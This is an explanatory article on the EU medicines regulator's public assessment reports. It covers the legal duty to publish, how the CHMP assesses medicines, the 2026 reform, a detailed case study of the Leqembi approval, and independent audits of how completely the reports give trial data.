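# European Public Assessment Reports: what the EU medicines regulator publishes about its decisions, and how good the reports are

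## How an EU medicine is assessed and why the assessment must be published

A European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) is the set of documents that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes about each medicine it has assessed for the whole European Union. The main document is the assessment report, a long scientific text that sets out the evidence on the medicine and the reasons for the experts' opinion. The EPAR also includes the approved texts for doctors and patients (the product information) and a few pages in plain language for the general public. EMA now calls these pages the medicine overview, but used to call them the EPAR summary for the public. The term "lay summary" covers both.

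The company that wants to sell a medicine designs and pays for most of the studies, then submits the results. Scientists at public agencies question the company for months and write the assessment report themselves, and the law obliges EMA to publish it. An EPAR's value to readers depends heavily on this arrangement, especially on who writes the text and who may cut it.

### Trials, study reports and the question EMA answers

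A clinical trial tests a medicine in people. Researchers usually assign patients at random to the new medicine or to a comparator, which may be an established treatment or a placebo (a dummy version with no active substance), and then compare the groups' outcomes. A company may run dozens of trials on one medicine, but approval is normally based on one or a few large ones, called pivotal trials.

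For each trial, the company writes a clinical study report, which gives the plan, the statistical methods, the results and the listings of side effects in full, often over thousands of pages. A journal article about the same trial might run to ten pages. The assessment report in an EPAR is between the two in detail and, unlike both, is written by people who do not work for the trial's sponsor.

EMA's experts assess whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, and whether the company has properly shown its quality, safety and efficacy. They do not assess whether it is worth its price, and a new medicine generally need not be better than treatments already on the market. Health technology assessment, a later and usually national evaluation, addresses those questions and informs decisions on price and reimbursement. EU law deliberately separates the two assessments and leaves prices and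 health insurance coverage to the member states. A medicine can therefore have a favourable EPAR and still not receive public funding in several countries, without either assessment being wrong.

### The agency, the committee and the rapporteurs

EMA is based in Amsterdam and has its own scientific staff, but most of the people who assess an application work for the national medicines agencies. The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) brings them together. Each member state nominates one member, as do Iceland and Norway, and the committee can add a few experts in fields it lacks. The CHMP alone is responsible for EMA's opinions on medicines for people.

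For each application, the CHMP appoints one member as rapporteur and another as co-rapporteur. The rapporteur leads the assessment with a team from his or her national agency. For example, a Swedish rapporteur might assess a new cancer drug with a team from the Swedish agency, while a co-rapporteur from another country checks or duplicates parts of the work.

EMA, which writes the EPARs, is legally independent of the companies that develop medicines, but most of its funding comes from the fees they pay. Lawmakers acknowledged this reliance on fees in a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles) of the agreed text for EMA's new founding law, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026). They added that EMA remains a public authority and that its integrity and impartiality need safeguarding.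 EMA also sometimes draws on experts who take part in companies' own research because, according to a separate recital, there are few experts in rare diseases and very new technologies, and many of them do such research. An expert with a conflict of interest may give observations before the assessment is final but may not take part in the discussion or the decision.

### From application to decision

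In the central procedure, one application leads to one authorisation valid across the EU. The procedure is compulsory for medicines made by biotechnology, advanced therapies such as gene therapy, medicines for rare diseases, and new substances for certain serious conditions, including cancer, diabetes and HIV. Companies can choose it for other innovative products. Many older and generic medicines are authorised by national agencies instead, so they have no EPAR.

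The company submits a dossier with its laboratory, manufacturing and clinical data. Once EMA has checked that the dossier is complete, a 210-day clock starts. The rapporteur and co-rapporteur circulate their first assessment at about day 80. Other committee members comment, and by day 120 the CHMP adopts a list of questions for the company. Some are minor, but others are "major objections", which would block approval if left unanswered.

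At this point the clock stops while the company prepares its answers, which commonly takes months. The clock restarts when the rapporteurs begin assessing the answers. The CHMP may then send a further list of outstanding issues or invite the company to explain itself in person. The 210 days include only the time the regulators spend on the assessment, so the whole process from submission to opinion often takes more than a year.

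The CHMP then adopts its opinion by consensus, or by majority vote if it cannot reach one. A company that disagrees can ask for a re-examination, for which the committee appoints a different rapporteur. The opinion is advisory. According to Citeline's *European CHMP Opinions and MAA Updates*, a trade publisher's running list of the committee's results, the European Commission takes the final, legally binding decision, usually within 67 days. If the Commission departs from the opinion, it has to explain why in detail.

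EMA publishes information on human medicines in stages, according to its guide (EMA, 2025). It posts a short summary of a favourable opinion on the Friday after the CHMP's monthly meeting. It publishes the EPAR around two weeks after the Commission's decision. About two months after the decision, it releases the clinical study reports that the company submitted, with the trial participants' identities removed.

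Outsiders can read the full reasoning in an EPAR only after the medicine has been authorised. An independent scientist who finds a flaw in the analysis can then press for a review or warn doctors, but can no longer affect the original decision.

### The duty to publish

The legal duty was weaker at first. Regulation (EEC) No 2309/93, adopted in 1993, created the agency, which started work in 1995 and was initially known as the EMEA. Article 12(4) required the agency to make the committee's assessment report and the reasons for a favourable opinion available to any interested person on request, without the commercially confidential parts. The agency went further than the law required by routinely preparing public versions, which it put on its website and called EPARs.

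Regulation (EC) No 726/2004 replaced the 1993 law, and its rules on authorisation have applied since November 2005. Article 13(3) legally required the agency to publish its assessment reports, which it was already doing, and wrote the name EPAR into law. The article is three sentences long, and most of what critics and defenders of EPARs argue about depends on a few of its phrases.

**"Immediately."** EMA must "immediately publish" the assessment report. Nobody has to ask any more, which is the largest single change from 1993. The article gives no number of days, however, and EMA's stated practice counts from the Commission's decision rather than from the committee's opinion. If the Commission takes its usual 67 days and EMA a further two weeks, the full report appears nearly twelve weeks after the experts reached their conclusion, even with everyone on schedule. (EMA does not always keep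 to the schedule.)

EMA must publish the assessment report and the CHMP's reasons for its opinion "in favour of granting" authorisation. Publishing only the opinion or a table of results would not meet this requirement. In principle, a reader should be able to see how the committee got from the evidence to its opinion. If members disagreed with the majority, EMA annexes their divergent positions to the public report.

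Article 13(3) requires EMA to publish the assessment report "after deletion of any information of a commercially confidential nature", but doesn't define that phrase. In 2012 guidance, EMA and the heads of the national agencies took it to mean information that is not public and whose release could harm the owner's economic interests or competitive position. They expected to find it mainly in manufacturing details, and much less in clinical trial results. Article 13(3) also has no public-interest test, whereas under the EU's general law on access to documents an overriding public interest can outweigh a commercial one. At least on the wording, a company therefore has a somewhat stronger case for a deletion under Article 13(3) than it would if a citizen had requested the same page under the general law.

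The EPAR must include a summary "written in a manner that is understandable to the public", with a section on the medicine's conditions of use. Lawmakers introduced this requirement in 2004, but set no reading level and no method for checking whether the public understands the summary.

Article 13(3) does not cover refusals because it refers only to opinions "in favour". A separate article requires only that information about every refusal, and the reasons for it, be open to the public. When a company withdraws its application before the opinion, EMA must publish the assessment report if one exists. In practice, EMA also publishes the CHMP's full assessment report after a refusal, within about two weeks of the Commission's decision. For withdrawn applications, it publishes the last report the committee adopted, within three months of the company's letter. Part of the record on failed applications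 therefore depends on EMA's policy, which EMA could change without Parliament's approval.

### Who drafts, who comments and who deletes

The rapporteurs' teams write early versions of the assessment report during the procedure for their colleagues on the committee. They revise these versions as the company's answers come in, and work with EMA staff to merge them into one CHMP assessment report. The committee adopts that report together with its opinion. If there has been a re-examination, the published report covers both the initial assessment and the re-examination.

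EPARs can puzzle new readers because most of the text was written for other regulators, who had the dossier in front of them, and only later became a public document. However, EMA's own writers draft the lay summary for people with no medical training.

The company receives the rapporteurs' assessments during the procedure because it has to answer them, and EMA must send it the final report with the opinion. EMA staff then prepare the public version and consult the company on it. The company can point out factual errors and mark passages it regards as commercially confidential, with reasons, but it has no say over the committee's conclusions.

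EMA makes the final decision on deletions. A company that objects can go to the EU courts, and several have done so over the release of other documents from their dossiers. The process for clinical study reports is similar, but the company does more of the work. It proposes the redactions, and EMA accepts or rejects them.

EMA controls the text of the report, but the company can argue for removing passages before release, and has a reason to do so. Patient groups and outside researchers have no comparable chance to argue for keeping those passages, and could hardly do so without knowing what they contain. EMA's staff have to represent that interest for them. Readers who suspect that something useful is missing can ask EMA afterwards for other non-confidential documents, which it may provide.

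### The 2026 reform

A new law, Regulation (EU) 2026/2648, is about to replace Regulation 726/2004. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European network for research on children's medicines, the European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026, and the law appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December. The law enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of its provisions apply only from December 2028.

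Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026) lists, among the parts of the reform that apply immediately, measures against medicine shortages, a reward for developing priority antimicrobials (medicines against infections, such as antibiotics), and "regulatory sandboxes" for testing new kinds of rules under supervision. The duty to publish assessments is not on that list, so Article 13(3) should continue to govern EPARs for another two years.

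Its successor is Article 16(3) in the final compromise text that the Council of the European Union circulated in February 2026. ECA's *EU Pharma Package* (2026), a news item for medicine manufacturers, reported that representatives of the member states had approved the deal behind that text. In March, the Commission's health department, DG SANTE, told industry in *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026) that the content was final but that legal references might still change before publication. The article numbers below are those of the February text.

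| Point | Regulation 726/2004 | New regulation (February 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for the CHMP's opinion | 210 days | 180 days |
| When EMA must publish | "Immediately" | "Immediately" |
| What EMA must delete | Commercially confidential information | The same |
| Plain-language summary with conditions of use | Required | Required |
| Justification for approvals on special terms | No separate rule in Article 13(3) | Must appear in the assessment report |
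| Environmental risk | No rule in Article 13(3) | EPAR must summarise the company's studies and EMA's assessment of them |
| Antimicrobials | No rule in Article 13(3) | EPAR must include specified extra information and any further obligations on the company |
| Full assessment report after a refusal | Not required by law | Not required by law |

The core of the duty is almost unchanged in wording, and its gaps remain. The article still doesn't say how many days "immediately" means, define commercially confidential information, or require anyone to check that the summary is understandable, as it must be.

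The addition about approvals on special terms probably matters most to doctors and patients. These approvals include conditional authorisations, which the Commission grants for an unmet medical need before the company has comprehensive clinical data, on condition that it completes the missing studies. They also include authorisations in exceptional circumstances, where the company has shown that it cannot supply comprehensive data. In these cases the evidence is thinnest and the decision depends most on the committee's judgement. CHMP reports already discuss the grounds for such approvals, but from 2028 EMA will have a specific legal duty to publish them.

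Under Article 14 of the new text, an applicant can also no longer withdraw its application on its own initiative once the CHMP has given its opinion. At present, a company can withdraw between the opinion and the Commission's decision, so that a medicine the experts rejected never receives a formal refusal. The change should mean that more negative opinions end in a refusal with a refusal EPAR, but how many more is hard to predict. Article 14 refers only to "the opinion", which could mean the first opinion or the one that follows a re-examination. Companies can also still withdraw earlier, when the list of outstanding issues suggests that a negative opinion is likely.

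Under the reform, companies will also have to submit raw data electronically for several types of application, which would let assessors rerun an analysis instead of relying on the company's tables. The CHMP may also consider evidence that EMA holds independently of the application. Article 16(3) does not require EMA to publish the raw data. The gap between what the regulator and outside readers can check may well grow, and readers would then depend more on the assessment report to learn what the assessors did with the data and what they found.

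The CHMP will do this work faster and alongside fewer specialist bodies. Europa Press reports that EMA will reduce its committees for human medicines from five to two, keeping the CHMP and the committee that monitors the safety of medicines in use. After a public call, the Commission will choose representatives of patients and healthcare professionals to sit on the CHMP. Two of the EPAR's intended audiences would then be represented on the committee that adopts the assessment report, although the reform gives them no special role in how the public version is written.

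Article 16(3) plainly requires EMA to publish the report itself, but Recital 13a of the February text mentions only "a summary of the European assessment report". A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. The mismatch looks more like loose drafting than an attempt to weaken the requirement.

EMA and the national agencies will write guidance and adapt their procedures between now and 2028, according to the timeline in EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*. They have wide freedom in doing so, because neither the old article nor the new one specifies how long an assessment report should be or which facts about a trial it must contain. EMA decides both in its own templates.

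## What a report contains, part by part

EMA publishes the documents in an EPAR on the medicine's own page on its website. Few readers need all of them.

| Document | Contents | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine overview (the lay summary) | Why the EU approved the medicine and how to use it, as questions and answers in every official EU language | General public |
| Summary of product characteristics | Approved uses, doses, warnings and side effects | Doctors and other health professionals |
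| Package leaflet | Instructions and side effects in simpler words | Patients |
| Assessment report | The evidence and the committee's reasons | Specialists |
| Risk management plan | Important risks, ways to limit them, and gaps in knowledge | Specialists |
| Procedural history and later reports | Changes since authorisation | Anyone checking whether the older documents are still current |

In its guide's list of these documents, EMA names the intended readers of the overview, the summary of product characteristics and the leaflet, but not of the assessment report. The report's obvious users are researchers, other regulators and health technology assessment bodies. EMA has routinely published the main part of the risk management plan only since 2023.

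The assessment report describes what the committee knew on the day of its opinion, and EMA puts later findings in separate documents. For example, the assessment report for Leqembi (lecanemab), a medicine for early Alzheimer's disease, is dated November 2024. The EU authorised the medicine on 15 April 2025, according to MedPath, a database of medicines and trials. EMA's *Scientific conclusions and grounds for the variation to the terms* (2026) is a separate document that followed a review of safety data for the six months to July 2025.

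### How assessors fill in the template

Assessors write the report in a template whose headings they may not change. The current version, EMA's *CHMP assessment report* (2025), begins with an executive summary, administrative details and the final outcome. It then covers the disease, the medicine's quality, laboratory and animal findings, clinical evidence, risk management and product information, and ends with the balance of benefits and risks.

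The executive summary can be at most half a page long. EMA tells its writers to give the majority's position there without going into any dissent, so someone who reads only the summary could miss that the committee was split.

In the benefit-risk part, the template labels each section "factual" or "assessment". Factual sections should contain results without value judgements. In the assessment sections, the rapporteur and co-rapporteur write separate views of the uncertainties, then merge these views into one position by day 120.

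EMA also tells assessors that they need not report all the data a company submits, and that they should remove from the benefit-risk section any uncertainty that has "not been fully resolved but no longer being pursued". This keeps the reasoning short, but a doubt missing from that section may have been raised and never fully resolved. Some of these doubts may still appear in the earlier discussion sections.

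Public officials are responsible for the whole report, but much of its factual wording comes from the company. EMA's *Revamp pilot report* (2026) acknowledges that assessors copy and paste a lot from the dossier when they draft their day-80 reports. For the pilot, EMA asked the companies behind 11 applications to fill in the factual sections themselves. Assessors kept a median of 74% of the companies' wording on efficacy (range 22% to 99%) and 64% on safety.

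The assessors also had to cut promotional language, add missing information and rebuild some safety sections because companies had used the wrong data sets. Most thought the companies' ready-written text saved them no time, but all found the ready-made tables useful. EMA's committees have since endorsed a plan to ask companies only for the tables in the clinical and non-clinical parts. Assessors may still have checked the company sentences they kept, and the pilot left the judgement sections to them, but a company that writes the first draft has some influence on which details readers see.

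### Leqembi: the application and the laboratory work

EMA's *Assessment report Leqembi* (2024) is 342 pages long and follows an older template, which has no executive summary and puts the recommendation after the benefit-risk part. It is an unusually informative example because the committee first advised refusal and then, less than four months later, advised approval for a narrower group of patients.

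The opening pages give the procedural history. The company, Eisai, applied on 9 January 2023. The committee sent it a list of questions in May 2023 and lists of outstanding issues in November 2023 and March 2024. EMA convened outside experts in March 2024, annulled that step after a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, and convened experts again in June. The committee gave its negative opinion on 25 July 2024. Eisai asked for a re-examination a week later, and the committee adopted a positive opinion on 14 November.

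These pages also list the topics on which Eisai had sought EMA's scientific advice since 2013, including whether one pivotal trial could be enough with support from an earlier study. They omit EMA's answers, so readers can't tell whether Eisai followed the advice.

The quality part covers how the company makes the medicine and keeps it pure and stable. Eisai grows lecanemab, an antibody, in hamster cells. The assessors go through the production steps and find them acceptable, but the published report often omits the figures behind that verdict. For instance, readers learn that Eisai set limits for the critical steps, but not what the limits are. From these passages alone, they can't tell whether EMA deleted the figures as confidential or the assessors never included them.

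The non-clinical part covers laboratory and animal studies, including toxicity studies. The clinical pharmacology part covers what happens to the medicine in the human body and how the dose relates to its effects. Lecanemab, for example, binds to clumps of amyloid beta, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and removes them. In the main trial, the average amyloid level on brain scans fell from 77.9 to 23.0 units in the lecanemab group.

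In July 2024 the committee concluded from this that Eisai had shown "proof of mechanism", meaning that the drug does what its designers intended, but had not sufficiently shown "proof of concept", meaning that removing amyloid helps patients. Changes in a patient's amyloid level poorly predicted changes in memory and daily functioning.

### The main trial result

The evidence of benefit came mainly from one pivotal trial, Study 301. It compared lecanemab with placebo for 18 months in about 1,800 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia due to Alzheimer's disease. The main measure was the CDR-SB, an 18-point scale of memory, judgement and everyday functioning where higher scores are worse.

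According to EMA, people on placebo worsened by 1.663 points on average and people on lecanemab by 1.213. The difference was 0.451 points (95% confidence interval 0.233 to 0.669), or about 27% less worsening. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.00005). The dispute was about whether patients would notice it.

EMA's outside experts agreed that they would not. They cited research that put the smallest meaningful change at 1 point for mild cognitive impairment and 1 to 2 points for mild Alzheimer's disease. Patient representatives at the meeting shared the experts' view. Eisai replied that people decline slowly at this stage, so any difference after 18 months must be small in absolute terms. This is a fair point about the threshold, since lecanemab would have had to prevent about 60% of the placebo group's decline to reach a one-point difference, but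 it doesn't show that half a point matters to patients.

The experts also doubted that the drug had caused the whole difference. Some participants left the trial early, and those who did worse on lecanemab may have been more likely to leave. When statisticians assumed that people with missing results had fared like the placebo group, the difference fell to 0.401 points, and in a worst-case analysis it was about 0.25.

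In addition, 26% of the lecanemab group had infusion reactions, against 7% of the placebo group, so some patients and carers may have guessed who was receiving the drug. Those guesses could have affected the CDR-SB result, because the score is based partly on carers' answers.

### The main harm

Drugs that remove amyloid can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain, which doctors see on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. These effects are called amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA). ARIA-E is swelling or leaked fluid, and ARIA-H is small bleeds or deposits left by blood. Most people with ARIA notice nothing, but a few have seizures or other serious symptoms.

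In Study 301, ARIA-E occurred in 12.6% of patients on lecanemab and 1.7% on placebo. ARIA-H occurred in 17.3% of patients on lecanemab and 9.0% on placebo. Brain haemorrhages more than a centimetre across were rare. EMA counted six cases on lecanemab and two on placebo when it included every reported case.

The risk depended heavily on a gene variant called ApoE4, which also raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. On lecanemab, ARIA-E occurred in 5.4% of patients with no copy of the variant, 10.9% with one and 32.6% with two. Patients with two copies also scored worse on the main scale with lecanemab than with placebo, although the committee later called the findings on benefit in this group inconclusive.

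Overall mortality in the 18-month trial was similar, with six deaths on lecanemab and seven on placebo. In the extension, in which everyone received lecanemab, three patients died with ARIA or a large brain haemorrhage. Two of them had two copies of ApoE4 and the third had none.

### How the committee weighed them in July

EMA used to give much shorter reasons for its opinions. Kouroumalis's slides, *EMA experience on the use of the B/R to the effect table* (2017), contrast the newer template with the 1995 authorisation of Taxotere, a cancer drug. The committee then briefly stated that the application contained "sufficient clinical data to support clinical safety and efficacy".

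EMA later began a project to make such judgements more consistent and easier to follow. According to PharmTech's trade news report *EMA improve benefit risk assessments*, the project team proposed four headings: favourable effects, uncertainty about them, unfavourable effects, and uncertainty about those. The headings are still in the template.

The effects table came out of the same project. The committee agreed to try it on live applications from January to May 2013, according to EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project*. Each row gives one important benefit or harm, the results for each treatment group, and a note on the strength of the evidence. The current template limits the table to fewer than ten effects, preferably fewer than seven.

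The table contains no weights or total score. Assessors choose the rows, and the committee has to argue in words how much each effect matters. In the 2017 slides, EMA listed common faults, such as counting one benefit twice under slightly different definitions, or leaving out the effects that had driven the decision.

The July table for Leqembi listed one benefit, the CDR-SB result, and described the effect as "of small magnitude". It listed four harms: ARIA-E, ARIA-H, brain haemorrhage and seizures linked to ARIA. The committee added that other doctors might manage ARIA less well than the trial's specialists had, and that its long-term consequences were unknown. It decided by consensus that the benefit did not outweigh these concerns. The formal ground for refusal was that Eisai had not sufficiently demonstrated safety.

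### What changed by November

Eisai narrowed its request to patients with one or no copies of ApoE4. EMA (2025) explained to the public that this removed 274 patients from the analysis of the main trial. Eisai still relied on the same trial, but it added longer follow-up data and reports from countries where doctors already used the drug.

| Result at 18 months | All patients: lecanemab / placebo | No copy or one copy of ApoE4: lecanemab / placebo |
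|---|---|---|
| CDR-SB difference in favour of lecanemab (cautious method for missing data) | 0.401 points | 0.535 points |
| Any ARIA-E | 12.6% / 1.7% | 8.9% / 1.3% |
| ARIA-E with symptoms | 2.8% / 0% | 1.6% / 0% |
| Any ARIA-H | 17.3% / 9.0% | 12.9% / 6.8% |
| Brain haemorrhage over 1 cm | 0.7% / 0.2% | 0.5% / 0.3% |

The narrower group had a somewhat larger average benefit and less harm. The evidence for less harm is stronger than the evidence for more benefit, because the risk rises with each copy of the gene and other research had found the same pattern. The larger benefit comes from an analysis Eisai devised after seeing the results, and leaving out the patients who did worst always raises the average. The committee noted that there was no plausible biological explanation for the apparent lack of benefit in patients with two copies.

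The rows of the effects table also changed. In July, the ARIA-E row covered all cases, 12.6% against 1.7%. In November, it covered only cases with symptoms, 1.6% against none. The rate of all cases had fallen by less than a third, but someone comparing the two tables quickly might think ARIA-E had become eight times rarer. The November table also listed three benefits instead of one, because EMA had added a memory test and a scale of daily activities.

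The committee also interpreted some of the same evidence differently. In July, it considered the case for Leqembi weaker because nobody had repeated the pivotal trial and an earlier trial had missed its main goal. In November, it wrote that its guidance did not strictly require a repeat, because the drug's mechanism was plausible and the earlier trial was supportive overall.

In July, the committee used the experts' threshold to judge the size of the benefit. By November, it considered the threshold a matter of debate and gave more weight to other analyses. In one of these, 53% of placebo patients in the narrower group worsened by 1.5 points on the main scale, compared with 35% of those on lecanemab. In another, lecanemab delayed decline by about six months. The committee relied on the six-month estimate despite having warned a few pages earlier that it assumed a steady decline, which might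 not be realistic.

The experts had also called repeated MRI scans a clear burden on patients. In November, the committee decided that the scans were a feature of the treatment that patients could consider for themselves, and left them out when weighing benefits against risks.

Excluding the patients at greatest risk was a good reason to reconsider the refusal, but it can't fully explain the new opinion, because the estimated benefit was still only about half the one-point threshold. Much of the change was in how the committee judged a small benefit. Readers can see this shift because EMA published both sets of reasons in one document.

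### Conditions and dissent

The recommendation sets out what Eisai must do after approval. Doctors may prescribe Leqembi only through a controlled access programme, which registers every patient before the first infusion. Eisai must also supply guides for doctors and warning cards for patients, study all EU patients on the drug, and report the study's progress yearly from September 2026. The product information rules out starting treatment in people who take anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots) and requires scans before treatment and before the 5th, 7th and 14th infusions.

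Sixteen committee members opposed approval and signed a dissent, which EMA printed with their names at the end of the report. They included three of the four people who had led the assessments: both rapporteurs from the original assessment and Peter Mol, the rapporteur for the re-examination. The committee adopted the opinion "by majority decision", but the recommendation doesn't include a vote count.

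The dissenters considered the benefit limited and of uncertain relevance, even in the narrower group. They pointed out that 16.9% of these patients still had some form of ARIA, about 2% had symptoms and 0.8% had a serious event. Some patients in this group had also died. The dissenters thought the access programme could help doctors choose suitable patients but could not make the drug itself safer. They also thought a study that followed only treated patients would be hard to interpret.

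The majority considered the rate of serious harm acceptably low with the new precautions. Both sides used nearly the same figures but disagreed about how much benefit would justify a small risk of death.

After the November opinion, the Commission asked the committee whether new safety information required any change, according to Alzheimer Europe's notice *European Medicines Agency reaffirms positive opinion on lecanemab to European Commission*. The committee decided in February 2025 that it did not. At the start of March, EMA had still not disclosed what the new information was, according to BioCentury's trade news report *EMA's CHMP reaffirms its decision to back Leqembi for Alzheimer's* (2025). The published assessment report has no section on this episode.

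### What a reader can and cannot check

About 128 of the report's 342 pages contain Eisai's case for re-examination, because EMA printed the company's submission before the committee's reply. Readers therefore need to check whether a passage comes from the company or the committee. For example, Eisai claims in its submission that it had characterised ARIA well, but the dissenters disputed this. Printing the submission also lets readers compare the company's arguments with the committee's answers point by point.

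Readers can also check the figures against each other, and several do not match:

- For the scale of daily activities, the July section gives a difference of 0.797 points in all patients, while the November section gives 2.016 for the same trial and time point. Neither section explains the discrepancy. The larger figure fits better with the 1.936 points in the narrower group.
- In November, the committee equated the CDR-SB difference of 0.535 points with 33.5% less decline. The average scores in its own table differ by 0.579 points, which does equal 33.5%, whereas 0.535 would be about 31%. EMA probably combined results from two ways of handling missing data.
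- The November section puts severe ARIA-E at 3% of patients in the narrower group. Eisai's table has 2 cases among 757 patients, or 0.3%. The 3% is the share of patients with ARIA-E whose case was severe.
- The timetable places two steps from autumn 2023 in October 2024.

None of these slips reverses a finding, but the first concerns one of the three benefits in the November table. The slips show that committee approval doesn't guarantee that every number is right.

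The Leqembi report leaves out the committee's lists of questions, although the July recommendation refers to concerns in one of them. The report includes some of the resulting discussion, but a reader can't match each question to its answer. In the 11 applications in EMA's pilot, the committee's day-120 report contained about 160 questions on average, half of them about quality.

A reader also can't rerun the analysis of missing data, which would require each participant's scores over time and the reason each dropout left, or judge whether lecanemab contributed to a particular death. Even the committee had little information about the four deaths reported from ordinary medical use, and it knew of no autopsies. Some tables cite the table in Eisai's clinical study report that their numbers come from, so anyone who obtains that report can check whether the figures match.

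## Audits of the reports on their own

The Leqembi report is one unusual case, and its gaps and small errors may not be typical. To judge EPARs more generally, researchers outside EMA have taken batches of reports and checked each one against the same list of questions, such as whether it gives the number of patients in each treatment group, or the size of the effect and how uncertain that estimate is.

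Audits like these are easy to repeat, because anyone can download the reports. An auditor who has only the EPAR can find missing or conflicting figures, but can't tell whether a figure that appears only once is correct, and often can't tell why a figure is missing.

### The drug bulletins' reviews of 1998 and 2000

The International Society of Drug Bulletins (ISDB), an association of newsletters that advise doctors and pharmacists on medicines, carried out an early audit in 1998. It chose nine EPARs, which date from 1996 and 1997 according to *Verbraucherschutz bei der Arzneimittelzulassung in Europa* (2001), an article in the society's German member bulletin Der Arzneimittelbrief.

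Even specialists found the nine reports confusing. They often couldn't tell where data came from, because references were missing or inadequate. Some sections had too much detail, while others left out relevant information. The society made many specific suggestions and asked the agency to use one format for every EPAR.

The agency's openness was already a public issue by then. In October 1998 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, ran an editorial titled "The European Medicines Evaluation Agency: open to criticism". Fernand Sauer, the agency's executive director, replied in EMEA's *An open letter to the Editor of the British Medical Journal* (1998). He wrote that publishing assessment reports was a radical idea that was bound to be difficult to put into practice, and that most national agencies still published none. This was a fair defence, because even a confusing EPAR gave doctors something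 to read and criticise, which they didn't have for most nationally approved medicines.

Sauer also promised to answer the society publicly by the end of the year, and the agency did so in December. According to The Pharma Letter's *EMEA pledges EPAR revision, assessment report guidance document this year* (1999), the agency promised to reorganise the EPAR so that the information went from simple to complex. It also promised to write guidance on the structure and content of the assessment report. The guidance would cover how the committee weighed benefits against risks and the main issues it discussed, so that the public could follow the events leading to an opinion.

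The society checked again in November 2000. Every EPAR now had the same eight sections, so the agency had kept its promise of a common format. Inside that format, however, the society found serious faults:

- Page numbers did not run through the whole report, and one section often had no connection with the next.
- Some EPARs gave contradictory information on the same point in two sections.
- Several versions of a section could be online at once, with no sign of which was valid.
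- The updates that readers could order by email did not match the versions on the website, and nothing marked what had changed.
- In some cases the agency had added new approved uses to an updated report without explaining why.

Der Arzneimittelbrief suspected that the agency wanted to mislead readers, and pointed out that the drug industry paid 60% of the agency's running costs. Most of the faults don't support that suspicion. Missing page numbers don't benefit drug companies, and the mismatched updates look more like poor document control at a young agency. The unexplained new uses are harder to excuse, because an EPAR exists to explain why the agency considers a medicine suitable for particular patients. The article doesn't give the number of reports the society read in 2000 or the number with each fault, so the contradictions may have been common or rare.

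Some reports were not online. Between 2005 and 2008, the French drug bulletin Prescrire sent the agency 81 requests for documents or further information, some of them for EPARs and updates that should already have been on the website.

### Missing numbers in trial results

The drug bulletins judged whether readers could navigate an EPAR. Later auditors examined whether the report gave enough numerical data to check its conclusions, usually starting with the results of the main trials.

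If patients on a new drug improve by 10 points on a symptom scale and patients on placebo improve by 8, the two-point difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much individual patients' scores vary. Researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of that variation, to get an effect size called Cohen's *d*. If the standard deviation is 4 points, *d* is 0.5, which by convention is a medium effect. If it is 10 points, *d* is 0.2, a small effect. Pooling the results of several trials in a meta-analysis requires this information for each trial, as well as the number of patients in each group. An EPAR that gives only the two averages, or reports only that the difference was statistically significant, is of little use for a meta-analysis.

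Barbui, Baschirotto and Cipriani (2011), three researchers at the University of Verona, examined how EPARs on psychiatric medicines reported phase III trials, the large late-stage studies that companies normally submit as pivotal. EMA had by then approved eight such drugs for 15 uses. In *EMA must improve the quality of its clinical trial reports*, they wrote that the EPARs documented the results poorly and inconsistently. Readers could not tell how much better a drug had done than placebo, so they could not form their own view of the evidence for approving it.

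Barbui and colleagues were surprised that earlier critics had asked for more information, such as whether the committee was unanimous and why a minority objected, but had ignored the quality of what the reports already contained. They also proposed a standard table for trial results. Also in 2011, Perehudoff complained in slides for the campaign group Health Action International (*Transparency of European medicines regulation*) that EPARs did not always state how many patients were in each arm of a study. She didn't say which reports she meant.

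EMA replied to the Verona researchers on 1 June 2011, a week after their article appeared. The agency said the transparency of its scientific discussions had been a priority since 1995, according to European Sources Online's *European Medicines Agency responds to criticism over clinical trial reporting* (2011). The *BMJ* also printed a letter from the agency on 20 June, Pott's *EMA's response to articles* (2011). Scrip's *EMA’s Pott welcomes panning of under par EPARs* reported that EMA welcomed the criticism. Neither news summary mentions a commitment to include particular figures, such as standard deviations, in the reports.

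The most detailed counts cover medicines for rare diseases, known as orphan medicines. In *Clinical evidence for orphan medicinal products*, Picavet, Cassiman and colleagues (2013) examined the EPARs of all 64 orphan medicines that had EU authorisation on 1 July 2012 and found 117 pivotal studies. They excluded nine because the EPARs gave too little information about them. Eight were reports from the medical literature and one drew on patient registries, so none was an ordinary company trial. The researchers assessed the other 108 with COMPASS, a checklist for evidence on orphan medicines.

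| Item | Trials for which the EPAR reported it (out of 108) |
|---|---|
| Description of the treatment | 107 |
| Main outcomes measured | 101 |
| Criteria for selecting patients | 100 |
| Exact p-values | 73 |
| Patients' characteristics, such as age and sex | 70 |
| Possible bias or confounding | 45 |
| Estimated results for every primary and secondary outcome | 39 |
| Measures of variability for every primary and secondary outcome | 15 |

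Assessors nearly always described a trial's aims, but they were much less thorough about who took part, what might have distorted the results and how precise the results were.

The test behind the figure of 15 trials was strict, because an EPAR failed if it omitted the variability of even one minor outcome. For 34 trials, almost a third, the EPAR gave no measure of variability for any outcome, which is more worrying. These trials were often small, with a median of 113 participants and a minimum of seven. Chance affects the results of small trials more, so readers have more need of a measure of uncertainty.

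The EPARs also lacked detail on randomisation. For 43 of the 70 randomised trials, the EPAR didn't describe the method used. The method matters because randomisation protects a trial against bias only if doctors can't predict or influence which treatment the next patient will get.

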